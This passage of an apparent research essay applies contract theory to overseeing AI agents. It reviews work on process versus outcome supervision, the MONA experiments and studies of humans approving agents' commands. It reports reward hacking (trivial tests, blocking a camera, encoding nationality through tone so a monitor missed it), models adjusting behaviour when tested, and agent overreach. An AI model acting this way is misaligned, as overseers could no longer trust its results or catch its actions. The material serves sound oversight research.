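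Rauba and colleagues make a weaker case for incentives. They write that a system's designer can restrict what agents are able to do or change what agents gain by doing it. Restrictions carry over easily to AI; a sandbox is one example. Changing what an agent gains works only if the agent wants something. Rauba and colleagues reply that models suit this kind of theory better than people do, because developers explicitly train them to optimize objectives. But a model trained with rewards doesn't necessarily seek reward afterwards, and they write that reward signals have not stopped models from acquiring self-preservation goals. They also concede that "contract" is ill-defined for AI, and suggest treating public release as the moment when the parties enter into one.

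### Eisenhardt's propositions for AI agents

Eisenhardt's propositions about the choice of contract rest on different assumptions, so they don't stand or fall together.

| No. | Proposition | With an AI agent as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Better information systems favor behavior-based contracts | Holds, provided someone can interpret the records |
| 4 | Uncertain outcomes favor behavior-based contracts | Loses its original reason, the cost of putting risk on the agent |
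| 5 | A risk-averse agent favors behavior-based contracts | Doesn't apply |
| 6 | A risk-averse principal favors outcome-based contracts | Fails, because the principal keeps the risk |
| 7 | Conflicting goals favor outcome-based contracts | Fails if the agent can make a bad result look good |
| 8 | Programmable tasks favor behavior-based contracts | Holds |
| 9 | Measurable outcomes favor outcome-based contracts | Holds if the measure covers everything important |
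| 10 | A long relationship favors behavior-based contracts | Weaker, because a new model may replace the one the principal has come to know |

Eisenhardt's sixth proposition predicts that a more cautious owner will prefer outcome-based contracts. This works in a shop because commission falls when sales do, so the staff share the owner's losses. If a coding agent deletes a customer database, its user can reject the work but can't make the agent share the loss. A user who worries more about such losses should do more to prevent them, for example by approving dangerous commands before they run. With AI agents, caution therefore tends to favor behavior-based oversight.

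The seventh proposition assumes that results are harder to fake than effort. Holmström's model of manipulation can show how much depends on this. Suppose that manipulation costs *k* times as much as real work, instead of the same. A reward of *b* for each unit of measured output then produces *b* units of real work and *b*/*k* units of manipulation, and the surplus is

*b* − *b*²/2 − *b*²/(2*k*).

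The best reward is *k*/(1 + *k*), which gives a surplus of half that amount. If manipulation and real work cost the same, the surplus is 0.25, as before. If manipulation costs a quarter as much as real work, the surplus falls to 0.10, and if it costs a ninth as much, to 0.05. A principal who could tell the two apart would get 0.50 in every case. For an AI agent, *b* stands for how strongly its training or instructions favor a good measured result, and the costs represent computation.

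Manipulating results can be very easy in software, where a few lines of code may make a test pass without fixing the bug. An agent whose goal was a working program would have no reason to write them. Conflicting goals therefore make checking more necessary but also make results less trustworthy. Eisenhardt's proposition still holds when results are hard to fake, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check.

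Similarly, in Su's simulation, paying bonuses for unverified claims of success left the agent's real success rate at about 55 percent, and a third of its claims were false with or without the bonus. Su chose in advance how likely the simulated agent was to make false claims, and made this less likely under closer checking, so the results aren't evidence about how real models behave.

Honest agents can have a milder version of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that a request to fetch coffee includes an unstated request not to hurt anyone in the break room. Following Holmstrom and Milgrom, they suggest rewarding the measurable part of a job less strongly when the rest is hard to measure. For instance, a developer might reward a self-driving car only weakly for speed, so that speed doesn't outweigh courtesy to other drivers, which is measured unreliably.

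### Paying the provider

An AI provider pays for computation, wants money, can turn customers away and can go to court, so contract theory applies to it with little change. A user can pass some risk to the provider by negotiating refunds or damages.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that the usual pricing gives providers poor incentives. Charging by the token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) rewards long-winded answers, while a flat subscription rewards cutting costs at the expense of quality. They favor outcome-based pricing, which Amazon also recommended in 2026 guidance. In one of Amazon's examples, the customer of an AI recruiting service pays a set amount for each successful candidate screened and another for each hire.

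The recruiting example has the same weakness as paying teachers by test scores. An employer may need a year to find out whether a new hire is any good, and by then the provider has been paid. The provider gains by finding people who will pass the interview and accept the offer. Outcome-based pricing is safer for work that the customer can check soon after delivery.

Checking quality also costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a provider that can secretly answer with a cheaper model than the customer wants. The customer first sees a cheap, rough signal of quality and may then buy a more accurate inspection. The contract sets in advance which signals lead to an inspection and what the provider earns in each case.

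They tested the idea on data from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with ratings of different models' answers. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The cheap first-stage signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the second-stage inspection was a human comparison with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the customer paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it, inspected the short answers, and paid $0.47 for each one that beat the reference. This contract made GPT-4o the provider's best choice and was worth $1.00 per answer to the customer, 14 percent more than the best contract without a second stage.

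The 14 percent figure depends on valuing each answer better than the reference at $2. Length was also informative only because GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, and a provider could tell either model to be brief. Saig and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the provider chooses only which model to run.

The cost of inspection can use up everything the customer stands to gain. In one example, a good model costs the provider 1 and gives the customer a benefit of 2, while a bad model costs the provider nothing and gives the customer no benefit. The customer can tell them apart only by inspecting, which costs 1. The good model creates a surplus of 1 before inspection, but the customer must spend 1 on inspection and pay the provider 1, which leaves the customer with nothing.

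Random inspection seems to solve this, though Saig and colleagues regard the contracts involved as impractical. The customer could inspect one time in ten and pay 10 whenever the inspection finds the good model. The provider still earns 1 on average, inspection costs only 0.1 on average, and the customer keeps 0.9. Inspecting one time in a hundred and paying 100 would leave the customer 0.99. Their objection is that the payments grow without limit while the chance of receiving one shrinks towards zero. Such a contract is the reward equivalent of Mirrlees's enormous penalty. If the customer may only reduce the payment after an inspection, never raise it, the gain in this example goes back to zero.

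The researchers also modeled payment for fixing software bugs, using the success rates of six OpenAI models on 500 real bug reports from the SWE-Bench benchmark. The customer runs two tests and can then pay to run eight more. Under the best contract, the customer runs the extra tests after both initial tests pass if tests are cheap, only after both fail if tests are more expensive, and never if they are more expensive still. A strong model presumably passes both tests more often than it fails both, so the customer runs the extra tests less often when only failures trigger them.

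These contracts influence which model the provider runs and how much computation it spends, but they don't give the customer control over what the agent does during a particular task. A provider that would lose money over a leaked password has a reason to train its agents more carefully. The next agent to find a password file will still act on the training it has, regardless of the contract's terms.

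### Shared values in firms and alignment by training

When a principal can judge neither conduct nor results, Ouchi's remaining option is shared values. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reach a similar conclusion from contract law. In their example, developers reward a robot for carrying boxes across a room. After training, a vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. A human mover with an equally narrow contract walks around the vase, knowing that the law and ordinary decency fill the gap in the agreement.

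The mover understands the norm and expects consequences for breaking it, such as a pay deduction, a lost job or a guilty conscience. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped for machines that could consult human norms in the same way, and thought that building in one community's values would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. Language models have since gained much of this understanding by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen still describe AI agents as lacking common sense and values of their own, which seems to overstate the lack of common sense. But a deployed agent doesn't have the mover's stake in the outcome, so its developers have to train it to follow norms as well as to know them.

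Training an AI model resembles what Ouchi's research laboratory does with its staff, and in some ways it is easier. The laboratory has to train each scientist separately and loses that training when one leaves. A developer trains a model once and can run any number of copies, so the turnover that weakens a clan is not a problem until a new model replaces them all. But if the developer misjudges the model, every copy has the same fault, whereas the laboratory's mistake would be limited to one scientist, and copies that check one another's work may all miss it.

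Members of a clan also see each other work for years, often outside any formal assessment. Developers can test a model far more than a job applicant would accept, but Rauba and colleagues cite evidence that models try to infer whether they are being tested and adjust their behavior accordingly, which makes a good test record weaker evidence than it appears.

Scientists absorb the values of the laboratory that employs them, but an AI agent gets its values from its developer and then works for a user, who may want something else. Kolt asks whether an agent should serve its user, its provider's commercial interests or the wider public, and leaves the question open. The conflict already appears in experiments. According to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Phelps and Ranson found in 2023 that a model shopping online for a user could put its earlier alignment training ahead of the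 user's preferences. This is reassuring if the user wants something harmful, but if the user merely has unusual tastes, delegation has failed.

Ouchi recommended relying on shared values when nobody can judge the work. Developers, however, instill values largely by scoring what a model does in training, so they still have to judge its conduct or its results, only earlier and on tasks they have chosen. They then rely on what the model learned to carry over to work that nobody will check.

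## Step-level and outcome-level feedback in training

Process supervision, which scores each step a model takes, resembles a behavior-based contract, and outcome supervision, which scores only the final result, resembles an outcome-based one. But a training reward affects an agent differently from pay.

### What a reward does to a model

Training a model on scores, known as reinforcement learning, involves no bargaining. It works whether or not the model wants reward or knows how the developer is scoring it. The model also keeps its habits after the scoring stops, whereas a salesperson may stop pushing a product when the commission ends.

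A model needs no compensation for risk, so a developer can base the whole reward on a very noisy result, but more noise means the developer needs more data. Suppose one way of doing a task succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent. A developer needs about 200 attempts at each for the difference to be twice its standard error. If luck later in the task narrows the gap to five percentage points, the developer needs about 800 attempts at each, which is expensive when each attempt takes an AI agent several hours.

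AI agents provide a new reason to accept Eisenhardt's fourth proposition, that uncertain outcomes favor behavior-based contracts. A score for a single step excludes the luck that comes afterwards, so the developer can learn from fewer attempts. However, more attempts only average out luck. If the score measures the wrong thing, training on more attempts makes the model better at that instead of the intended task.

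### How much extra data outcome supervision needs

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes takes only moderately more data than learning from steps. Many researchers had assumed it must take far more, because when a fifty-step task fails, the final score doesn't show which step was at fault.

In one setting, a learner has a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Each record lists the situations the agent met, the actions it took and its total reward, but not the reward for each step. The learner works out the missing step rewards from the totals. If two trajectories differ in only one step and their totals are 0.7 and 0.5, that step must account for the difference of 0.2. With thousands of trajectories, the learner uses least-squares regression to pick, from a set of candidate scoring rules, the one whose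 step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals.

Let *J*(*π*) be the average total reward of a policy *π*, which is a rule for choosing actions, and let *Ĵ*(*π*) be the learner's estimate of it from the inferred step rewards. Total reward lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every policy satisfies

|*Ĵ*(*π*) − *J*(*π*)| ≤ constant × √(*H*³ · *C*(*π*) · log(*N*/*δ*) / *n*).

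| Term | Meaning | Effect on the data needed |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of recorded trajectories | Halving the error takes four times as many |
| *H* | Number of steps in each trajectory | Twice as many steps take up to eight times the data |
| *C*(*π*) | Coverage: the largest ratio between how often *π* takes an action in a given situation and how often the recorded agent did | Twice the ratio takes twice the data |
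| *N* | Number of candidate scoring rules, which must include the true one | Squaring the number at most doubles the data |
| *δ* | Accepted risk that the bound fails | A much smaller risk takes only slightly more data |

Coverage is the most important of these conditions. Suppose the recorded agent chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the learner wants to evaluate a policy that always takes the first. At each step, that policy takes the first action twice as often as the recorded agent did, so *C* is 2. But the recorded agent took the first action at all 20 steps in only about one in a million trajectories, so the ratio for whole trajectories is about a million. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals might depend on this whole-trajectory ratio. Jia and colleagues' main technical result is a proof that the step-level ratio is enough.

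The example assumes that the situation at step 12 doesn't depend on the previous 11 choices. A language model's situation normally includes all the text so far, so the two ratios are the same by the last step. Coverage can then be so poor that the bound is too loose to be useful. Poor coverage also hurts a learner that has step rewards, so it isn't necessarily a reason to collect them.

The theorem leads to a simple procedure in which the learner infers step rewards from half the data, uses them to label the other half, and runs any algorithm designed for process supervision. The extra loss is at most the bound above, where *C* is the value for the worst policy the algorithm might produce.

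Developers can also generate step scores automatically by having a model finish the task many times from a given point and counting how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues proved that the right score for a step is its advantage, meaning how much better the chosen action is than the policy's average action at that point. Using the success rate as the score instead can lead to worse policies. For example, a step that lowers the chance of success from 95 to 90 percent would still score high, mostly because of earlier steps.

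Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much extra data outcome-level feedback requires. Each step can earn up to 1, so a trajectory of *H* steps can earn up to *H*. Their algorithm needs about *H*⁴*C*/*ε*² trajectories to come within *ε* of the best policy, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is one more factor of *H* than with a reward for every step, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor in general. The hard cases in their proof have only two actions, good coverage and no randomness in how actions change the situation, so the difficulty comes entirely from replacing *H* rewards with one total.

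The *H*⁴ here and the *H*³ in the earlier bound are not directly comparable because the two bounds use different units. If the error is a fixed fraction of the maximum reward, *ε* grows with *H*, and Ren and Xie's requirement becomes *H*²*C* divided by the square of that fraction. Doubling the number of steps then requires four times the data.

### When every step has to be right

These results assume that step rewards add up, which may not hold in a proof, where one invalid step can make the whole proof worthless. Ren and Xie showed that when a trajectory counts as a success only if every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2*ᴴ* trajectories, where *H* is the number of steps, even with good coverage. At 50 steps, *H*³ is 125,000 and 2*ᴴ* is about a million billion.

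A combination lock with 20 switches, each either up or down, shows where the difference comes from.

| Feedback after each attempt | Attempts needed to learn the combination |
|---|---|
| Which switches are right | 1 |
| How many switches are right | At most 20 |
| Whether the lock opened | Up to about a million |

With a count of correct switches, the learner can flip one switch at a time and see whether the count goes up or down. If the learner is told only whether the lock opened, almost every attempt gets the same feedback, whether it has 19 switches right or none.

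This worst case assumes a learner that starts by guessing. A model that already gets each step right 90 percent of the time will get all 20 right in about 12 percent of attempts, so it has plenty of successes to learn from under outcome supervision. That helps explain why developers have trained strong reasoning models largely on whether their final answers were correct. But the same model would complete a 100-step task without error only about once in 38,000 attempts.

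*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies a different obstacle, also found in factories, in which each stage of a process can blur the effects of earlier stages. Polishing, for example, makes good and bad parts more alike, so a final test reveals less about the earlier steps. If each stage preserves at most a fraction *η* of the signal, a step *d* stages from the end leaves at most *ηᵈ* of its signal in the result.

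In simplified form, the final results of *n* trajectories can reveal whether a step was good only if *n*Δ²*ηᵈ* is at least about 1, where Δ² is the strength of the original signal. The farthest such step is at a distance of

*d* = ln(*n*Δ²)/ln(1/*η*),

which Emadi calls the critical horizon. In his example of a 50-stage semiconductor process, Δ² is 0.2 and the manufacturer tests 10,000 finished wafers. With *η* = 0.85, the critical horizon is about 47 stages, so final tests can't reliably identify faults in the first few. With *η* = 0.90 it is 72 stages, and final tests are enough.

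Collecting more data helps very little here. With *η* = 0.85, ten times as many wafers would extend the critical horizon by only 14 stages. By the same formula, evaluating the first stage from final tests alone takes about 17,000 wafers. Adding one checkpoint halfway through helps far more, because no stage is then more than 25 stages from the next test, which reduces the number of wafers needed to about 290.

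Emadi proved that evenly spaced checkpoints protect best against the worst case if every stage degrades the signal equally. If some stages degrade it more than others, the manufacturer should place each checkpoint as far along as the data allow, which puts more checkpoints where the signal degrades fastest. The number of checkpoints has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the process, or the data requirement will grow exponentially.

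Running a model many times from the same point is only a partial substitute for checkpoints, because the runs tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, then no matter how many runs there are, they provide no more information than ten independent runs would.

| Analysis | How steps determine the result | Data needed as the number of steps grows |
|---|---|---|
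| Jia and colleagues | Step rewards add up, and the data cover each step well | At most a polynomial |
| Ren and Xie, first case | The same | A polynomial with one more factor of *H* than process supervision |
| Ren and Xie, second case | Every step must succeed | Up to an exponential |
| Emadi | Each later step blurs the effect of earlier ones | Exponential in the distance from the step to the result |

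The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Emadi notes that coverage gets exponentially worse with length in his setting, so it does not meet the conditions under which Jia and colleagues found a small gap. He also asks a different question, how to tell whether a particular step was good. When the goal is only good results, misjudging an early step that has almost no effect on them does little harm, at least until the learner's later steps improve enough for the early one to matter.

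A coding agent's work doesn't fit any of these cases exactly. Some of its results are additive, since passing eight of ten tests is better than passing two. But deleting the wrong database can ruin the rest of its work. An agent also often notices a failed command and tries something else, which a person entering a lock combination can't do after a single attempt.

### Experiments on mathematics

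The first thorough comparison was *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and counted both wrong final answers and correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

Outcome supervision produced about as many correct answers as process supervision and needed fewer labels. Correct reasoning required either feedback on individual steps or a reward model, a second model trained to score the first one's work, that imitated this feedback. The best results reduced wrong answers from 16.8 to 12.7 percent and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0 to 3.4 percent, so a developer who looked only at final answers would have missed most of the benefit.

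In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI also found a difference in final-answer accuracy, using a set of harder competition problems called MATH. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then had each model choose the best of up to 1,860 solutions per problem for 500 test problems. The process-supervised model chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the outcome-supervised model and 69.6 percent for taking the most common answer.

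The two reward models were trained on different data, which makes the six-point gap hard to interpret. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which a large reward model replaced the human labelers and both methods learned from the same solutions. Process supervision was still better. But they used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions and did not train the model that wrote them, so the experiment shows that step labels produce a better judge of mathematical solutions, but not whether they would help a model write better ones.

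### Experiments on tool use

Each step an AI agent takes gets a response from the outside world, unlike a step in a proof. Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) built *ToolComp*, a benchmark of 485 questions that a model answers by combining tools such as a search engine, a calculator and Python. They trained reward models on separate, synthetic data, in which GPT-4o judged and corrected the steps of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each reward model then had to choose the best of 30 attempts at each question.

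When the base Llama model generated the attempts, the process-supervised judge chose a correct one 42.65 percent of the time, compared with 23.89 percent for the outcome-supervised judge. When a fine-tuned version generated them, the process-supervised judge chose a correct one 60.25 percent of the time, about 11 percentage points more than the outcome-supervised judge.

The lead depends heavily on how the judge combines step scores into one score for the attempt. Using the best step's score gave 60.25 percent. Using the worst step, the average or the product gave between 23 and 26 percent, far below the outcome-supervised judge. The researchers appear to have compared these methods on the benchmark itself, so the 60.25 percent figure is probably somewhat inflated.

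Lightman and colleagues had multiplied their step scores, which makes sense in mathematics because one bad step usually spoils a solution. Nath and colleagues found that using the worst-step or average score penalized attempts in which the model made a mistake and recovered. The highest-scoring step also tended to come late in an attempt, where steps better indicate whether the attempt succeeded. Their best process-supervised judge may therefore have worked partly by recognizing when an attempt ended well.

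They also varied what counted as a step. In their format, a step consists of a thought, a choice of tool, the tool's input and the tool's response.

| Unit that received a label in training | With the tool's response | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole step | 60.25% | 55.43% |
| Each part of a step separately | 49.48% | 45.70% |

Finer feedback made the judge worse, and Nath and colleagues suggest this may be because detailed labels are noisier. Including the tool's response improved the judge. The most useful label therefore covered a whole action and its immediate result, which falls between judging conduct and judging outcomes. As in the MATH experiment, the researchers trained only the judges and left training an agent with the judges' scores to future work.

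Human labels for steps are expensive, so researchers have tried to get step-level judgments from outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues had already noticed that the outputs of a reward model trained on final answers tended to match human judgments of individual steps. In September 2026, Fan, Cong and colleagues developed this into a training method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. A model reasons in writing about a solution, labels each step as right or wrong, and then judges whether the final answer is correct. Only this last judgment earns a reward. Since checking the steps helps the model judge the answer correctly, training should also reinforce careful checking.

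ProcessBench tests how well a model finds the first error in a mathematical solution. With 3,200 labeled solutions, the method raised a small Qwen model's score on this test from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus scored about 79 without special training for the task. Two earlier methods that learn from outcomes scored below 46, even with 197,000 labels.

The written reasoning was essential. When another version of the model gave its labels without reasoning first, training improved its step judgments by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. The method seems to strengthen an ability the model already has, so a model that can't check steps may not acquire that ability this way.

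The gains were much smaller on agent tasks. Across three models, accuracy at finding the first bad step in an agent's trajectory rose 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, and the best model still found it only 49.1 percent of the time. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent may fail because it gathered too little evidence, explored unproductively or never took a necessary action. There may be no clearly wrong step, so a judge learns less about the agent's steps from knowing that the agent failed.

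They support this explanation with a lower bound on how much information the written reasoning must contain about the steps. The bound is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model reasons, minus the uncertainty due to errors in the verdict, minus the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if every step's label were known. Suppose success and failure are equally likely at first, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the verdict is wrong 10 percent of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. If the steps fully determine the outcome, as they nearly do in mathematics, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about them. If half a bit of uncertainty would remain, as it might on an agent task, the bound falls to 0.03 bits.

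Even the larger figure is a weak guarantee, because reasoning that shows only that there is a mistake somewhere could satisfy it. Something like this may have happened to one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As training went on, it kept its improved accuracy on outcomes, but its judgments of steps got worse.

The training that made the small Qwen model better at finding errors also did little to improve how well it chose answers. When the model picked the best of eight solutions to mathematics problems, it was right 72.8 percent of the time before the training and 73.3 percent after.

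### Replacing later rewards with approval

In these experiments, step labels mainly improved accuracy. They can also prevent reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developer wouldn't want. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which works only if they can recognize the bad behavior.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, for cases in which humans can't detect reward hacking. It targets hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a reward that arrives later.

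Scoring every step doesn't prevent such hacks by itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm credits an action with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow, so an action with a mediocre score is still worth taking if it makes a later score easy to get. MONA removes that credit. The action earns only its immediate reward, *rᴵ*, plus an approval score, *rᴬ*, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

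reward for an action = *rᴵ* + *rᴬ*.

The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer can approve of a first step that only helps much later. But the overseer has to be able to see the plan's value. This is like an employment contract that pays a bonus for each decision the manager considers sensible and no commission on results.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. That score had a weight of 0.1, and the code's score was the share of the tests it passed. If the code would pass 60 percent of a thorough set of tests and all of a trivial set, and both sets are correct, the model would score higher by writing the trivial set.

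| Tests | Score for tests | Score for code | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favors trivial tests. MONA removes this incentive but doesn't create one for thorough tests, because the approval score doesn't measure thoroughness.

After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked to write code that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA model's code called the standard sorting function. The MONA model scored lower on the tests that the models wrote themselves but higher on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same feedback, so the difference came from how the algorithm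 assigned credit.

The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it did too well on these problems to have room to improve. They acknowledge that this probably affected what it learned.

In the second experiment, the model summarized a fictional loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's finances indicated the right decision only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

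The model given ordinary training scored higher than the MONA model, which scored about 0.4. A monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost none in the ordinary model's summaries. That model had learned to convey nationality through tone, summarizing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The swap did not affect the MONA model's score.

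This is the most worrying result for developers who plan to read agents' logs. A reviewer who read the summaries one at a time would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers found the bias by comparing many pairs of applications that differed only in nationality, which they could do because they already knew what to look for.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push only one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect a reward for both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalyzed the original experiment's data and found that the agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. MONA also stopped the cheating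 in an agent that had already learned to cheat.

This overseer was unrealistically good because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly. When they added errors to the approval, the agent succeeded less often. Letting the agent also learn from rewards a few steps ahead restored its performance. It still didn't cheat when the number of steps was small, but with too many steps it started blocking the camera.

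Farquhar and colleagues also tried a fourth setting, where two models bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the models to collude and MONA to prevent it. The models never settled into collusion under either method, so the experiment couldn't show a benefit from MONA. MONA's three successes come from settings designed to make cheating possible and rewarding, and don't show how often ordinary training leads to such behavior elsewhere.

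### What the method costs and where it fails

MONA lowers total reward almost by definition, because the developer no longer trains the model to maximize it. The researchers wanted this in the loan experiment, but it would be a loss if the model had found a good strategy that the overseer didn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who scored each move as it was played would probably have discouraged it.

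Prendergast's model predicts this cost when the agent knows more than the overseer. MONA deliberately makes agents conform, like Prat's doctors, who prescribed whatever would impress the clinic. This conformity is worthwhile if a plan the overseer can't understand is more likely to be a hack than a discovery, or if a hack would do much more harm than a discovery would do good. It has no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning perfectly.

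MONA doesn't always reduce performance much. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the overseer's approval correctly reflects the value of acting optimally from then on, MONA finds an optimal policy. If the approval instead reflects how well a particular expert would do from then on, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because developers could still catch and correct most reward hacking.

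MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, a model could still read its tests and write code that returns each expected answer without solving the problem. A developer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. The method also doesn't remove bad tendencies from elsewhere in a model's training. It only stops this stage of training from rewarding plans that lead to later hacks.

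The method's protection also depends on keeping actual results out of the approval score. When the researchers scored each loan summary by whether a separate, fixed model made the right decision from it, the hack returned. The model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone led the other model to favor Welsh applicants.

Relying on a better forecaster can cause the same problem. If an overseer used a prediction market to estimate how well a summary would work, traders might notice the hidden signal and bet that the decision would score well. The overseer would then reward the hack without understanding it. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a principal-agent problem between the overseer and the forecaster. Approval is safest when it is based on what the overseer can explain, but this kind of approval also teaches the model the least.

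A practical system would need a model to give most of the approval, since people can't score every step of training. Heath tried this on the grid by training simple classifiers to predict whether an action was intended behavior or cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely pushes a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether the learned approval prevented cheating or just failed to teach the agent the task.

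## Experiments and usage records on people who approve agents' actions

MONA protects against hidden hacks only if the overseer can tell a good step from a bad one. Users who approve an agent's actions step by step must make the same judgment, usually with less time and a desire to get the task finished. Several studies from 2026 measured how well people do this, and usage records from coding agents show how often users refuse an agent's proposed actions.

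### One dangerous command among many

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier with human reviewers. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, where they answered permission prompts as they worked. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was being measured.

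The testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic also published how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the other figures in the table can be calculated from these rates by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
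| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester who reviewed everything alongside the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 percent. They were least useful on these commands, perhaps because commands that a model classifies as harmless also look harmless to a person.

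The testers also got worse as they went on. Early in a session they refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5 percent, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests more readily as they pile up. Part of the decline may come from differences between testers, since people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers randomized when the dangerous commands appeared.

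Even early in a session, testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so fatigue isn't the main problem. Some may not have read the commands or cared what happened to a test environment. Others may have read them without understanding them, which is Arrow's hidden information problem and affects a fresh reviewer as much as a tired one. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

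Users working on their own projects have more to lose than the testers did, and they know which files matter, so they might catch more dangerous commands. But they don't think anyone is evaluating them, which might make them less careful. The 13.6 percent figure is good evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous commands without noticing, but weak evidence of how often users do so at work.

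Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the result supported a change the company wanted. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. Gusto, a customer Anthropic quotes, had at least one block in about 10 percent of its sessions. That doesn't sound disruptive, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

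Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, also tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7 percent isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

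Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

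This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This conflicts with the experiment less than it seems to, because an engineer examining one important change has a very different task from a tester answering a fiftieth routine prompt.

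### Deciding in advance or one action at a time

One possible remedy for too many prompts is to let users write general rules before the agent starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge.

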